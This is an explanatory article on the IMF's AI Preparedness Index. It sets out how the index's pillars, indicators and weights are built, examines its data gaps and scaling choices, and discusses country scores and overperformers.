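# The IMF AI Preparedness Index: How It Is Built, What It Shows and How It Is Used

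## What the index measures and how it was launched

Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) use the AI Preparedness Index (AIPI) to rate how ready countries are to adopt artificial intelligence (AI), on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher scores mean greater readiness. Eight economists introduced the index in a January 2024 paper about AI and jobs, and the IMF published the scores on its website that June.

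The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency and regularly reviews the economies of its 191 member countries. AI matters to that work because it could change which economies grow and how fast. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said in a speech that AI is "rapidly becoming a key driver of countries' relative fortunes" (Kurtenbach, *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt and regulate AI*, 2026). A week later, in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), Georgieva wrote that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade.

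### Exposure and preparedness

The index began as the last part of *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a study of how many of the world's jobs AI could affect and which workers would gain or lose. The study is a staff discussion note, a format in which IMF researchers publish policy work to invite debate. It carries the usual disclaimer that the views belong to its authors and not necessarily to the IMF.

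Cazzaniga and colleagues start with AI exposure, the share of a country's jobs whose tasks overlap strongly with what AI can do. They took the underlying measure from earlier researchers, who matched 10 applications of AI against 52 human abilities and weighted each match by how much an occupation relies on that ability. An occupation counts as highly exposed if it scores above the median. They then split the highly exposed occupations into those AI will probably assist, such as judges, and those it may replace, such as clerks. Both judges and clerks work with text that AI handles well, but few societies would let a machine pass sentence unsupervised.

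| Country group | Highly exposed, AI likely to assist (% of jobs) | Highly exposed, AI more likely to replace (% of jobs) | Total exposure (% of jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Emerging market economies | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 26 |

Worldwide the figure is about 40 percent. Georgieva still cited that number, and the 60 percent for advanced economies, in October 2026.

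The cutoff for high exposure is the median, so roughly half of all occupations count as highly exposed regardless of how capable AI is. The 60 percent share therefore reflects the kind of work people do in rich countries, which have many managers, professionals and office staff, rather than how many jobs AI can do. The averages also hide wide variation among low-income countries, where the share of jobs with low exposure ranges from 54 percent to 96 percent.

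Exposure also does not measure whether a country can use the technology. A bank clerk in a town with no reliable internet has the same exposure score as a bank clerk in London. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that their exposure framework leaves out the supply of computing infrastructure and workers' ability to learn new skills. Yet a country needs both to get the gains they estimate. Their simulation of the British economy assumes that AI adoption reaches its full potential. Output rises by almost 10 percent if AI does little to support the workers it could assist, and by 16 percent if it supports them strongly and also raises productivity.

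Poorer countries might lose ground because of AI. IMF economists give the example of call centers in emerging markets, which AI systems could replace, with the business moving back to advanced economies. But they say poorer countries might instead adopt AI as quickly as they adopted mobile phones, and use it where doctors and teachers are scarce. They created the preparedness index to try to measure which countries are in a position to benefit.

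### The four pillars

Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knew in 2024 what an economy needs to use AI widely, so they relied on research into how earlier technologies spread between countries. They drew four groups of conditions from this research, which form the index's equally weighted pillars.

The digital infrastructure pillar covers whether people and firms can get online cheaply and securely, and whether commerce and public services have already moved online. The human capital and labor market policies pillar covers schooling, digital skills, how easily workers can change jobs and what help they get when they do. The innovation and economic integration pillar covers research, credit and openness to foreign trade, money and people, on the reasoning that most countries will import AI before they develop their own. The regulation and ethics pillar covers whether the law can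 adapt to digital business and whether the government can enforce it. Despite its name, this pillar contains no indicator of AI law or of ethical rules for AI.

The economists call the first two pillars foundational preparedness, because a country cannot adopt AI without connections and skills. They call the other two second-generation preparedness, because innovation and good regulation should raise the gains once adoption has begun. They think a modern law on digital business will do less for a country whose firms are offline. Georgieva was still calling for foundational preparedness in November 2026, when she told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen to "quickly prepare" their digital infrastructure, labor markets and workers, according to MercoPress' *IMF’s Georgieva at APEC* (2026).

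Some evidence supports the split. Cazzaniga and colleagues compared each pillar with the share of workers employed in information and communications across 142 countries. In low-income countries, digital infrastructure and human capital were closely correlated with a larger digital sector. In advanced economies, regulation had the strongest correlation, followed by innovation. One would expect this pattern if countries need the foundations first. But these are simple correlations, and causation could easily run the other way, since a large digital sector creates demand for broadband and programmers. They also concern an older technology, and employment in telecoms and software is little direct evidence of how a country uses AI.

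The split between foundational and second-generation pillars does not affect the score, because all four pillars have equal weight. A country can therefore make up for weak foundations with strong second-generation results, even though the theory treats the foundations as prerequisites.

### What the authors claimed to improve

Other AI readiness indices already existed. Cazzaniga and colleagues name one, from the British consulting firm Oxford Insights, and claim that the IMF index improves on it and similar indices in two ways.

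The AIPI measures readiness to adopt AI, not leadership in inventing it. An index of invention would mostly show that the United States and China are ahead, which is of little use to a finance ministry in Zambia. Every country faces the question of adoption, so the scores are meaningful at all income levels. The index still captures some invention, though. One indicator in the innovation pillar counts scientific publications and patents in frontier technologies, and the methodology note that accompanies the dashboard, the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, justifies counting science and engineering graduates by their importance for AI research and development.

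The second claimed improvement is the attention to workers who have to change jobs. Countries score higher for retraining programs and for covering more of their population with social protection. This distinguishes the index but also stretches the meaning of "preparedness". Broadband helps a country adopt AI, while unemployment benefits mainly help it cope with the consequences, which is the reason the IMF gives for including them. A high score can therefore reflect an ability to use AI, to support the people it displaces, or both.

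The comparison with Oxford Insights is also a little unfair, because that index has a different purpose. *Beyond the AI Divide*, a World Bank working paper (Mandon, 2025), describes it as a measure of how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Mandon chose the AIPI for his study partly because it covers the whole economy, but mainly because he expects a multilateral institution to face more scrutiny than a private firm. His main reason concerns the publisher and doesn't show that the IMF's numbers are better.

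### From 125 countries to 174, then 165

The January 2024 note says the index covers 125 countries: 32 advanced economies, 56 emerging markets and 37 low-income countries. These are the countries in the chart that compares preparedness with exposure. But the pillar charts include 142 countries, and a table in the annex lists 174 economies.

The annex table runs from South Sudan to Singapore in an order that matches the scores published later. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, an article on an Indian government portal about the dashboard's launch, places China 31st, India 72nd, Sri Lanka 92nd and Bangladesh 113th. Counting back from Singapore in the table gives the same four positions. So the staff had almost certainly scored all 174 economies before the dashboard existed, and the smaller numbers in the note probably reflect which countries also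 had the employment data for the charts.

On June 25, 2024, *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (Melina 2024) announced a public dashboard of the index covering the 174 economies. Giovanni Melina, one of the eight economists who wrote the January note, presented the dashboard as a response to outside interest in the index and as a tool to help governments and researchers identify where a country needs to act.

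The announcement also used stronger language about jobs. In the launch text, which infoDOCKET's *New Research Tool* (2024) reproduced, AI "could endanger" 33 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 24 percent in emerging markets and 18 percent in low-income countries. These figures match the middle column of the table above, but in January the economists had described the jobs more carefully, as ones where AI was more likely to replace human tasks.

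Then the coverage shrank. On December 23, 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies because it had data for too few of the indicators in one of their pillars. For seven of them the gap was in innovation and economic integration:

- Afghanistan
- Macao SAR
- the Maldives
- Puerto Rico
- São Tomé and Príncipe
- South Sudan
- Uzbekistan

Somalia lost its score because of human capital and labor market policies, and Taiwan (in IMF usage, Taiwan Province of China) because of digital infrastructure. Every digital infrastructure indicator comes from the United Nations, one of its agencies or the World Bank. Taiwan is a member of none of them, and this, rather than the state of its networks, is probably why it lost its score.

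After the nine withdrawals, 165 of the 174 economies still have an overall score, although the IMF document that lists the withdrawals still gives the coverage as 174. The change matters most at the bottom of the scale. Before the revision, DP Tribune's news story *US tops world ratings for AI preparedness* named South Sudan, Afghanistan, the Central African Republic and Somalia as the four least prepared countries. Only the Central African Republic still has a score. Older copies of the data are also in circulation. The files behind Mandon's study, which the World Bank keeps in its public research repository, date from November 2024, a month before the revision.

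### How to read the dashboard

The dashboard is part of the DataMapper, the IMF website's tool for charting its datasets. It has interactive maps and charts of the overall score and each area of preparedness, and it groups economies by the IMF's categories of advanced, emerging market and low-income. Visitors can download the numbers as spreadsheets. The World Bank repository holds five of these files, perhaps one for the overall index and one for each pillar. According to the methodology note, the data are available on request, which presumably refers to the indicators behind the scores.

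The January note uses "low-income" more broadly than many readers will expect, and includes Ghana and Vietnam in that group. The World Bank, which sorts countries by income per person, places both higher. *AI readiness is a policy choice*, a World Bank blog post by Mandon, discusses 24 countries, including Ghana and Vietnam, and counts only Rwanda among them as low-income.

The pillar numbers need some care too. Each one appears as a contribution to the total, and since there are four equal pillars, Mandon notes, none can contribute more than 0.25. A figure of 0.11 for digital infrastructure looks terrible on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is a little under half of the possible maximum. To put a pillar on the 0 to 1 scale, multiply by four. Here is India's line, with the contributions as Deccan Chronicle's *India scores lower than some Asian peers in AI preparedness* gives them:

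| Pillar | Contribution (at most 0.25) | On a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Human capital and labor market policies | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Innovation and economic integration | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Regulation and ethics | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| **Overall AIPI** | **0.49 (sum)** | **0.49 (average)** |

India's relative strength is regulation, and its scores on the other three pillars are close enough for rounding to matter. A contribution of 0.11 could be anything from 0.105 to 0.115, or 0.42 to 0.46 after multiplying by four, so the small gap between India's human capital and infrastructure scores may be mostly an artifact of rounding. Rounding also explains why some contributions don't add up to the published total. The four contributions for the United States sum to 0.76, but its published total is 0.77.

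### The year the scores describe

All the scores are for 2023, but some of the underlying data are older because the staff used the latest year available for each indicator.

The IMF labels the AIPI an annual index, but 2023 seems to be the only year it has published. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reports 2023 values of 0.771 for the United States, 0.698 for France and 0.635 for China, the three countries it studies, from a query of the IMF's data interface on October 20, 2026. The American and Chinese figures round to the ones that newspapers printed from the original dashboard. The withdrawals of December 2024 appear to be the last change to the data.

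Three years is a long time for a measure of AI preparedness, though it would not be for a measure of schooling or trade openness. Tran points out that the 2023 observations predate many deployments of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and many changes in regulation. The scores also don't reflect what governments have done since, such as extending broadband or retraining civil servants. Because the AIPI has only one year of data, it cannot yet show whether any country is becoming better prepared.

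## How a country's score is calculated

IMF staff built the index from 29 existing indicators, taken from eight institutions listed in the IMF's methodology note. Five are the United Nations (UN) and its bodies for labor (ILO), telecommunications (ITU), trade and development (UNCTAD) and postal services (UPU). The other three are the World Bank, the World Economic Forum (WEF), which runs the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, and the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favors free markets.

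### The 29 indicators

| Indicator | Source | Perception-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital infrastructure** | | |
| Internet users per 100 people | UN | |
| Main fixed telephone lines per 100 people | UN | |
| Mobile subscribers per 100 people | UN | |
| Fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people | UN | |
| Wireless broadband subscriptions per 100 people | UN | |
| Cost of internet access relative to income | ITU | |
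| Secure internet servers per million people | World Bank | |
| Postal reliability | UPU | Yes |
| Use of mobile phones for online transactions | World Bank | |
| Online public services | UN | Yes |
| **Human capital and labor market policies** | | |
| Years of schooling, enrollment and adult literacy | UN | |
| Public education spending (10-year average) | World Bank | |
| Skillset of graduates | WEF | Yes |
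| Digital skills among active population | UN | |
| Science and engineering graduates (10-year average) | World Bank | |
| Female share of those graduates (10-year average) | World Bank | |
| Flexibility of wage determination | WEF | Yes |
| Link between pay and productivity | WEF | Yes |
| Internal labor market mobility | WEF | Yes |
| Retraining and job-matching policies | WEF | Yes |
| Social protection coverage | ILO | |
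| **Innovation and economic integration** | | |
| Research and development spending | World Bank | |
| Publications and patents in frontier technologies | UNCTAD | |
| Domestic credit to the private sector | World Bank | |
| Mean tariff rate | Fraser Institute | |
| Non-tariff trade barriers | Fraser Institute | Yes |
| Free movement of capital and people | Fraser Institute | Yes |
| **Regulation and ethics** | | |
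| Legal framework's adaptability to digital business models | WEF | Yes |
| Government effectiveness, and voice and accountability | World Bank and UN | Yes |

Some of these indicators are odd choices for an index about AI. The IMF includes fixed telephone lines because they reflect how mature a country's communication network is, and advanced digital services build on that network. This reasoning fits countries that laid telephone cables first and added broadband later, but many poorer countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones, which lowers their scores. Levy Yeyati (2025) compares seven AI readiness and governance indices in *Are we ready for AI?* and objects that most of them apply the same standard to countries with universal broadband and countries where people go online by phone.

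The case for including postal reliability is a little stronger. Online shopping produces data that AI systems can use, and it depends on parcel delivery. The IMF adds that a reliable postal service depends on good logistics, digital technology and skilled workers, all of which AI adoption also requires.

The wage indicator is more contentious. Countries score higher if individual firms set wages than if unions and employers bargain centrally, because the IMF expects flexible firms to compete for scarce skills and adjust faster as AI changes the work. It concedes that central bargaining could also help by encouraging employers to retrain their current workers, but the score doesn't reflect this. Levy Yeyati argues that choices like this are value judgments about how an economy should work, and I think the wage indicator is a fair example.

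Half the indicators in the innovation pillar measure openness to trade, capital and people. Mandon warns that this may make China's score too low, because the country has strong domestic innovation but relatively high barriers.

### What "regulation and ethics" measures

The smallest pillar has two indicators. One comes from a World Economic Forum survey of business executives about their own countries. According to the Forum's *The Global Competitiveness Index 4.0 Methodology and Technical Notes* (2019), executives rate how fast the law is adapting to digital business models, such as e-commerce, the sharing economy and fintech, from 1 ("not fast at all") to 7 ("very fast"). The other indicator covers how well the government works and how far citizens can hold it to account.

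Neither indicator covers AI rules, so if a government passed an AI law and set up an agency to enforce it, the score would change only if executives or governance experts changed their general opinion of the country.

The pillar's name still misleads people. In the trade press article *How the IMF used research to reveal weak AI ethics*, Seow (2025) presents the index as evidence about AI ethics around the world. Mandon attributes several countries' strong results on the pillar to their AI ethics frameworks. For Malaysia, he cites national AI guidelines from September 2024 and an AI office that opened that December, neither of which can have affected a score for 2023.

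Levy Yeyati describes two other indices that do track AI governance. The AGILE Index has 43 indicators for up to 40 countries. It also measures AI development, and its correlation with the AIPI is 0.72. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers more than 120 countries, concentrates on ethics and rights, and barely correlates with any of the other indices. So a high AIPI score is probably a poor guide to whether a country has rules for AI.

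The label of the second line has changed twice since January 2024, when Cazzaniga and colleagues called it "overall governance". A correction that March changed it to "government effectiveness", and the label in the methodology note now also includes voice and accountability. The IMF doesn't explain whether the data changed too.

### The formula

For each indicator, the staff take the latest available value for every country. They then rescale it with min-max normalization:

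normalized value = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values in the whole sample. The country with the lowest value gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1. Where a high number is bad, as with the cost of internet access, the staff reverse the indicator so that a higher score is better.

Each pillar score is the simple average of its normalized indicators, and the AIPI is the simple average of the four pillar scores. Suppose internet use ranges from 10 to 100 users per 100 people across countries. A country with 55 users per 100 people gets a normalized score of (55 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.5. Internet use is one of ten indicators in its pillar, and the pillar is a quarter of the index, so this score adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 to the country's AIPI.

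### How much each indicator counts

Equal weights for pillars mean very unequal weights for indicators, because the pillars differ so much in length. If each line in the list counts once, the weights are:

| Pillar | Lines | Weight of each line (% of index) | Perception-based lines | Their combined weight (% of index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | 2.5 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Human capital and labor market policies | 11 | 2.3 | 5 | 11.4 |
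| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | 4.2 | 2 | 8.3 |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | 12.5 | 2 | 25.0 |
| **Total** | **29** | | **11** | **49.7** |

The survey question about digital business law therefore weighs five times as much as internet use. This ratio arises because the staff found ten indicators for one pillar and two for another, and it seems unlikely that anyone chose it on purpose. If they count government effectiveness and voice and accountability separately, each regulation indicator weighs 8.3 percent, still more than three times the weight of internet use.

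Suppose national averages on the law question run from 2 to 5.5. If a country's executives raise their average rating by half a point, its score rises by 0.14 on the indicator and almost 0.02 on the whole index. To raise its index score as much through internet use, with the same range as before, the country would have to bring another 64 people in every 100 online.

About half of the index consists of opinions, and almost a quarter of the index comes from the World Economic Forum's survey. The Forum's share may be slightly higher, because the IMF credits the digital skills indicator to the UN, but the Forum has an indicator with exactly the same name. The Forum counted 16,936 business respondents in its 2019 survey, an average of roughly 120 per economy.

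Executives would notice if a country's laws were not enforced, whereas a count of laws would reward the country for them anyway. But an executive in Denmark and one in Chad may have very different ideas of what "very fast" means, and the formula treats their answers as if they meant the same thing.

### Why ratios of scores mislead

The worst-performing country in the sample sets the zero point, which shifts when that country's performance changes. A country that scores 0.6 is therefore not twice as prepared as one that scores 0.3.

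If countries' values on an indicator range from 10 to 100, countries with values of 70 and 40 score 0.67 and 0.33, so the first seems to be doing twice as well. If the lowest country then improves from 10 to 30, the same two countries score 0.57 and 0.14, and the first seems to be doing four times as well. Both scores have fallen and the gap between them has grown from 0.33 to 0.43, although neither country's value has changed.

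This has little effect on a rough idea of where a country stands, but it matters more in calculations that use the score as a quantity, such as the IMF productivity model that multiplies by it. It would also distort comparisons over time. If the IMF published a second year of scores, it would have to keep the 2023 minimums and maximums, or a country's score could fall even though the country had improved.

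The World Economic Forum avoids the problem in its own index by fixing the ends of the scale. For survey questions the ends are 1 and 7, the lowest and highest possible answers. The IMF's method has the advantage that nobody has to decide what a perfect value would be for, say, research spending.

But this scaling leaves the scores open to outliers. If one country has 1,000 secure servers per million people and the next has 200, the second country scores about 0.2 and the rest score lower. Such an indicator barely separates most countries, whatever its official weight. The World Economic Forum limits this problem by capping extreme values and, for a few indicators, using logarithms. The IMF doesn't mention either step in its description.

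### A strong pillar can hide a weak one

The simple average is also hard to reconcile with the idea that some pillars are prerequisites. Cazzaniga and colleagues write that digital infrastructure would be "of limited use" without workers who have the skills to exploit it, yet a country with excellent networks and very few skilled workers can still score quite well.

Compare a country that has three pillars at 0.8 and one at 0.2 with a country that has all four at 0.65:

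| Method | Pillars of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 | Four pillars of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Geometric mean | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Lowest pillar only | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so one very low score lowers the result sharply. It fits the economists' account of infrastructure and skills better than the simple average does. Nobody knows exactly how far one pillar can make up for another in AI adoption, but the simple average assumes that a point gained on one fully offsets a point lost on another.

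In a footnote, the economists discuss an alternative called a constant elasticity of substitution formula, which lets the designer choose how easily one component can replace another. They object that strong innovation could partly make up for weak regulation under this formula. But that objection applies more strongly to the simple average they chose, which is the special case of the formula in which strong innovation *fully* makes up for weak regulation.

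The choice of average makes little difference for a country whose pillar scores are close together. India, for example, scores 0.49 under both methods. The choice would affect countries with a single severe weakness, and a finance ministry would want an index to reveal that kind of weakness.

### The check with principal component analysis

Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting may give important components too little weight and minor ones too much, and that averages are sensitive to extreme values. They therefore recalculated the index with principal component analysis (PCA), which derives weights from the data.

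Principal component analysis (PCA) weights a group of indicators so that their sum varies as much as possible between countries. Indicators that rise and fall together get large weights, and those unrelated to the rest get small ones. The staff calculated this sum for each pillar, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 and added up the four results. They call the scores "indistinguishable" from those produced by simple averaging, but give no figure for how closely the two sets match.

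This is decent evidence that the exact weights inside a pillar have little effect on the results. I would expect that anyway, since rich countries tend to do well on most of the indicators, so almost any sensible weights would put them near the top.

The PCA check uses no data on AI adoption, so it can't show that the weights reflect what adoption requires. It also gives the four pillars equal weight and adds them up, so a high score on one pillar can still offset a low score on another.

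The PCA check also provides almost no information about the most heavily weighted indicators, the two in the regulation pillar. Analysts usually standardize indicators before running PCA, so that each has the same spread. PCA always gives equal weights to two standardized indicators that are positively correlated. If the staff followed the usual practice, the regulation pillar was bound to pass the check.

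### Old data

The "latest available value" can be quite old. Most of the IMF's links for the World Economic Forum indicators lead to charts for 2017 to 2019. The Forum used these indicators in its Global Competitiveness Index, and Georgia Tech Panama (2023) still listed 2019 as that index's last reported year. The IMF may have obtained later survey answers, but nothing in its documentation suggests it did.

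The 2019 figures are weighted averages of the 2018 and 2019 surveys, so almost a quarter of a score labeled 2023 probably consists of opinions that executives gave at least three years before the release of ChatGPT. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, Bank for International Settlements, 2026) still uses the 2023 scores, although those opinions were about seven years old by then.

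The delay matters little for indicators that change slowly, such as literacy and the quality of government, and the staff deliberately use 10-year averages for education spending and science graduates. It matters more for the question about how quickly a country's laws adapt to digital business, which has the largest weight of any survey item. A country that had not updated its laws by 2019 may have done so since.

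### Missing data

The IMF publishes a pillar score if a country has data for at least 25 percent of the pillar's indicators. Because of this rule, nine economies had no overall score in December 2024. The rule is still very lenient, since a country can in principle get an overall score with data for nine of the 29 indicators: three of the ten for infrastructure, three of the 11 for human capital, two of the six for innovation and one of the two for regulation.

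The IMF doesn't explain how it handles missing data, but it probably averages the indicators that are available, which gives each of them more weight. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Competitiveness Report 2019* (2019) covers 141 economies, while 165 have an overall AIPI score, so at least 24 of them have no survey data from that year. Unless the staff found older figures, those countries have no value for five of the eleven human capital indicators, and their whole regulation score comes from the line on government effectiveness and accountability, which then makes up 25 percent of the index.

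Rich countries can have data gaps too. In 2019 the World Economic Forum stopped applying its internal labor mobility question to seven city states because moving between regions means little in a place that small. Singapore, which has the highest AIPI score, was one of them.

Levy Yeyati argues that countries with better statistics and stronger survey response rates tend to look more ready in indices of this kind. Under the IMF's method, missing data could either lower or raise a country's score, because the score rises if the missing indicators are ones on which the country would have done badly. The methodology note doesn't list how many indicators each country has, so readers can't tell whether a score is based on 29 indicators or nine.

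## Country scores and the gap between rich and poor economies

Singapore has the highest AIPI score, followed by Denmark, the United States, the Netherlands and Estonia. Mandon lists the IMF's 2023 scores for most large economies, including these:

| Economy | AIPI score |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.801 |
| Denmark | 0.779 |
| United States | 0.771 |
| Netherlands | 0.766 |
| Estonia | 0.76 |
| Germany | 0.753 |
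| United Kingdom | 0.731 |
| China | 0.635 |
| Brazil | 0.501 |
| India | 0.493 |
| Rwanda | 0.437 |
| Sri Lanka | 0.436 |
| Bangladesh | 0.384 |
| Nigeria | 0.336 |
| Ethiopia | 0.254 |
| Sudan | 0.233 |

Press figures sometimes differ by a hundredth. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, gave Sri Lanka 0.43 when the dashboard came out.

### The advice against ranking

The IMF says the index should serve as a guide to areas for improvement "rather than being used for ranking purposes", because several indicators are based on people's opinions. Several organizations have still used it to rank countries or regions. NDTV reported India's rank alongside those of its neighbors, and CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, published a top five. Export Finance Australia's *Advanced economies lead the way in AI preparedness* names the four highest scorers. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) reports that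 Latin America and the Caribbean ranks sixth of nine regions.

The scores at the top are too close together for the exact order to mean much. The United States scores only 0.018 higher than Germany, and at least five other countries fall between them. Scoring half a point higher on the survey question about digital business law, a difference worth almost 0.02 in the earlier example, would bring Germany roughly level with the United States.

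Scores are even closer together in the middle of the ranking. Fourteen other countries in Mandon's sample of 125 score within 0.02 of India, so India's rank of 72nd could easily have been 67th or 80th. Larger gaps, such as Denmark's lead over Bangladesh, are more reliable because no plausible change in one survey answer would reverse them.

### Averages by income group

ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives 2023 averages of 0.72 for the G7 group of large advanced economies, 0.66 for the European Union, 0.52 for Asia and the Pacific and 0.43 for emerging market economies. The IMF's low-income group is unusually broad, so the World Bank's income groups give a clearer picture of the poorest countries. These are simple averages of the scores that Mandon lists, without Afghanistan, Taiwan and Uzbekistan, whose scores the IMF later withdrew:

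| World Bank income group | Economies | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 43 | 0.66 | Kuwait, 0.461 | Singapore, 0.801 |
| Upper-middle | 38 | 0.47 | Libya, 0.245 | China, 0.635 |
| Lower-middle | 30 | 0.38 | Republic of Congo, 0.277 | Philippines, 0.498 |
| Low | 11 | 0.30 | Sudan, 0.233 | Rwanda, 0.437 |

The averages fall steadily with income, but the groups overlap. Kuwait scores lower than India, and Rwanda scores far higher than Libya.

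Low-income countries trail on all four pillars, according to Cazzaniga and colleagues, who are most concerned about their weak digital infrastructure and lack of digital skills. Georgieva wrote in October 2026 that advanced economies are "three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries".

She presumably divided one group's average pillar score by the other's. The result doesn't mean that rich countries have three times as many broadband lines, because zero on this scale is only the worst score in the sample. The ratio also doesn't give the size of the gap, since averages of 0.75 and 0.25 would produce a ratio of three, but so would 0.6 and 0.2.

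The average overall score for high-income countries in the table is only about 2.2 times the low-income average, so infrastructure is probably among the pillars where poor countries are furthest behind.

The infrastructure pillar may also miss part of the problem, since it has no indicator for electricity or data centers. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 percent of the world's people and 0.6 percent of its data-center capacity, and that unreliable power is one obstacle to AI in South Asia. Firms can rent computing power from abroad, which makes the shortage of data centers less serious, but they still need electricity for their own computers.

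### Preparedness and exposure together

In January 2024, Cazzaniga and colleagues plotted the preparedness of 125 countries against their AI exposure. They divided the chart into quadrants at the median of each measure. Advanced economies and some emerging markets are mostly in the quadrant with high exposure and high preparedness. Low-income countries tend to be low on both.

Low exposure means that AI threatens fewer jobs in a poor country, which is partly good for its office workers, but also that AI can raise output in fewer jobs. Suppose AI makes every exposed worker who uses it 10 percent more productive. If two thirds of exposed workers use it in advanced economies, where 60 percent of jobs are exposed, output rises by about 4 percent. If one third use it in low-income countries, where 26 percent of jobs are exposed, output rises by about 0.9 percent. The income gap then widens, even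 if nobody in the poor country is worse off than before.

In this example, better preparedness closes only part of the gap. If the low-income countries used AI at the same rate as the rich ones, their output would rise by only 1.7 percent, because so many of their workers are in farming and manual jobs.

Cazzaniga and colleagues add that capital could flow out of poorer countries as AI raises the profits of firms in richer ones. They call these effects highly uncertain and say AI might instead let firms move more kinds of work to poorer countries.

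The chart is weaker evidence than it looks, because both of its measures rise with income. As countries get richer, they gain office jobs as well as broadband, so they would likely spread out along a diagonal even if preparedness had nothing to do with AI. The chart also divides countries at the median, so about half will always count as less prepared, however well prepared they all are.

### Variation within Latin America

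AIPI scores vary widely across Latin America and the Caribbean. RT en Español's *Los países de Latinoamérica y el Caribe que están mejor preparados* (2026), an article from Russia's state broadcaster, lists scores from the World Bank's *Latin America and the Caribbean Economic Update* (2026). Chile leads with 0.59, ahead of Uruguay (0.55), Costa Rica (0.54) and Mexico (0.53). Barbados, Brazil and Panama have 0.50, and Haiti and Venezuela are last with 0.27. The average for OECD members outside the region, most of them rich countries, is 0.69.

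Chile scores about the same as Greece or Romania, while Venezuela scores close to Iraq, so the regional average of 0.43 is a poor guide to either country's score.

The Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ranks the same countries in a different order from the AIPI. Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial* reports that Chile is still first, but Brazil is higher, in second place, and Mexico is lower, in eighth. Panama, which ties with Brazil on the AIPI, scores 39.3 points to Brazil's 68.4.

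Levy Yeyati argues that AI readiness indices put Latin America at a disadvantage because they reward formal strategies and patents but leave out informal economies and practical uses of AI. This criticism only partly applies to the AIPI, which counts patents and does not measure how informal businesses use AI, but gives no credit for AI strategies.

The World Bank thinks the main constraint in Latin America and the Caribbean is "absorptive capacity", the ability of workers, firms and governments to use AI, rather than access to the best models. Its press release for the report, *América Latina y el Caribe se mantiene estable* (2026), names management ability, workers' skills and firms' capacity to reorganize as the main barriers to productive use, ahead of cost and access. The AIPI covers skills but has no indicator of how well managers run their firms. A country could therefore raise its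 score by extending broadband without reducing the problem that most concerns the World Bank.

### How closely the scores follow income

Income group alone accounts for about 73 percent of the variation in scores among the 122 economies in the averages above. This isn't surprising, because many of the indicators measure things that cost money. Rich countries can afford broadband, universities and research, and their people spend a smaller share of their income on internet access.

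Index scores are strongly linked to national income, so a country's income already predicts most of its score. This doesn't make the index wrong, since wealth probably does help countries adopt AI. But it does mean the index is useful mainly for countries that score higher or lower than their income would predict.

Mandon also looked for older causes. He took 67 historical, political and economic variables from research on growth and used Bayesian model averaging, which fits many models with different combinations of variables and estimates how likely each variable is to belong in the best explanation. Life expectancy in 1960 had the highest probability, at 99.8 percent. The number of years a country had been open to trade had a probability of 95 percent, though one of the AIPI's pillars measures trade openness directly. Revolutions and coups, which were associated with lower scores, had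 a probability of 69 percent.

Life expectancy in 1960 largely predicts a country's score, which suggests that the score mostly measures long-run development. A government would find it hard to change its score much within a few years.

### The 24 countries that beat their predictions

Mandon mainly asked which countries are better prepared than the structure of their economies would suggest. He measured that structure with the Economic Complexity Index, which Hidalgo and Hausmann introduced in 2009. A country gets a high value if it exports many different products that take a lot of know-how to make. Mandon combined this trade measure with a similar one based on research papers, both for 2021–22, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

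He then fitted a straight line through the data, giving populous countries more weight:

predicted AIPI = a + b × complexity

For high-income countries, his predicted score is roughly 0.294 + 0.509 × complexity. Singapore, with a complexity of 0.718, has a predicted score of 0.66 but an actual score of 0.80. The United States has the highest complexity in the sample, and its actual score of 0.77 is slightly below its predicted 0.80.

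Complexity explains 79 percent of the variation in scores across the 125 economies, or 70 percent with the population weights. Mandon counts a country as an overperformer if it scores above both its predicted score and a minimum based on the average and median of its income group. He calls high-income overperformers "global overperformers" and the rest "local overperformers."

| Group | Minimum score | Overperformers, with actual minus predicted score |
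|---|---|---|
| Global (high-income) | 0.7 | Singapore 0.141, New Zealand 0.099, South Korea 0.092, Australia 0.091, Denmark 0.068, Hong Kong 0.050, Norway 0.034, Finland 0.028, Netherlands 0.019, Japan 0.013 |
| Local (upper-middle-income) | 0.5 | Kazakhstan 0.160, China 0.102, Malaysia 0.086, Albania 0.061, Costa Rica 0.035, Ukraine 0.025, Indonesia 0.017 |
| Local (lower-middle- and low-income) | 0.4 | Vietnam 0.068, Morocco 0.061, Sri Lanka 0.053, Rwanda 0.049, Ghana 0.031, Tunisia 0.028, India 0.022 |

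Some of these margins are so small that losing half a point on the digital law question would take Japan or Indonesia off the list. The minimum scores also strongly affect which countries qualify. The United Arab Emirates scores 0.128 above its prediction, a wider margin than any global overperformer except Singapore, but it doesn't qualify because its score of 0.63 is below the minimum.

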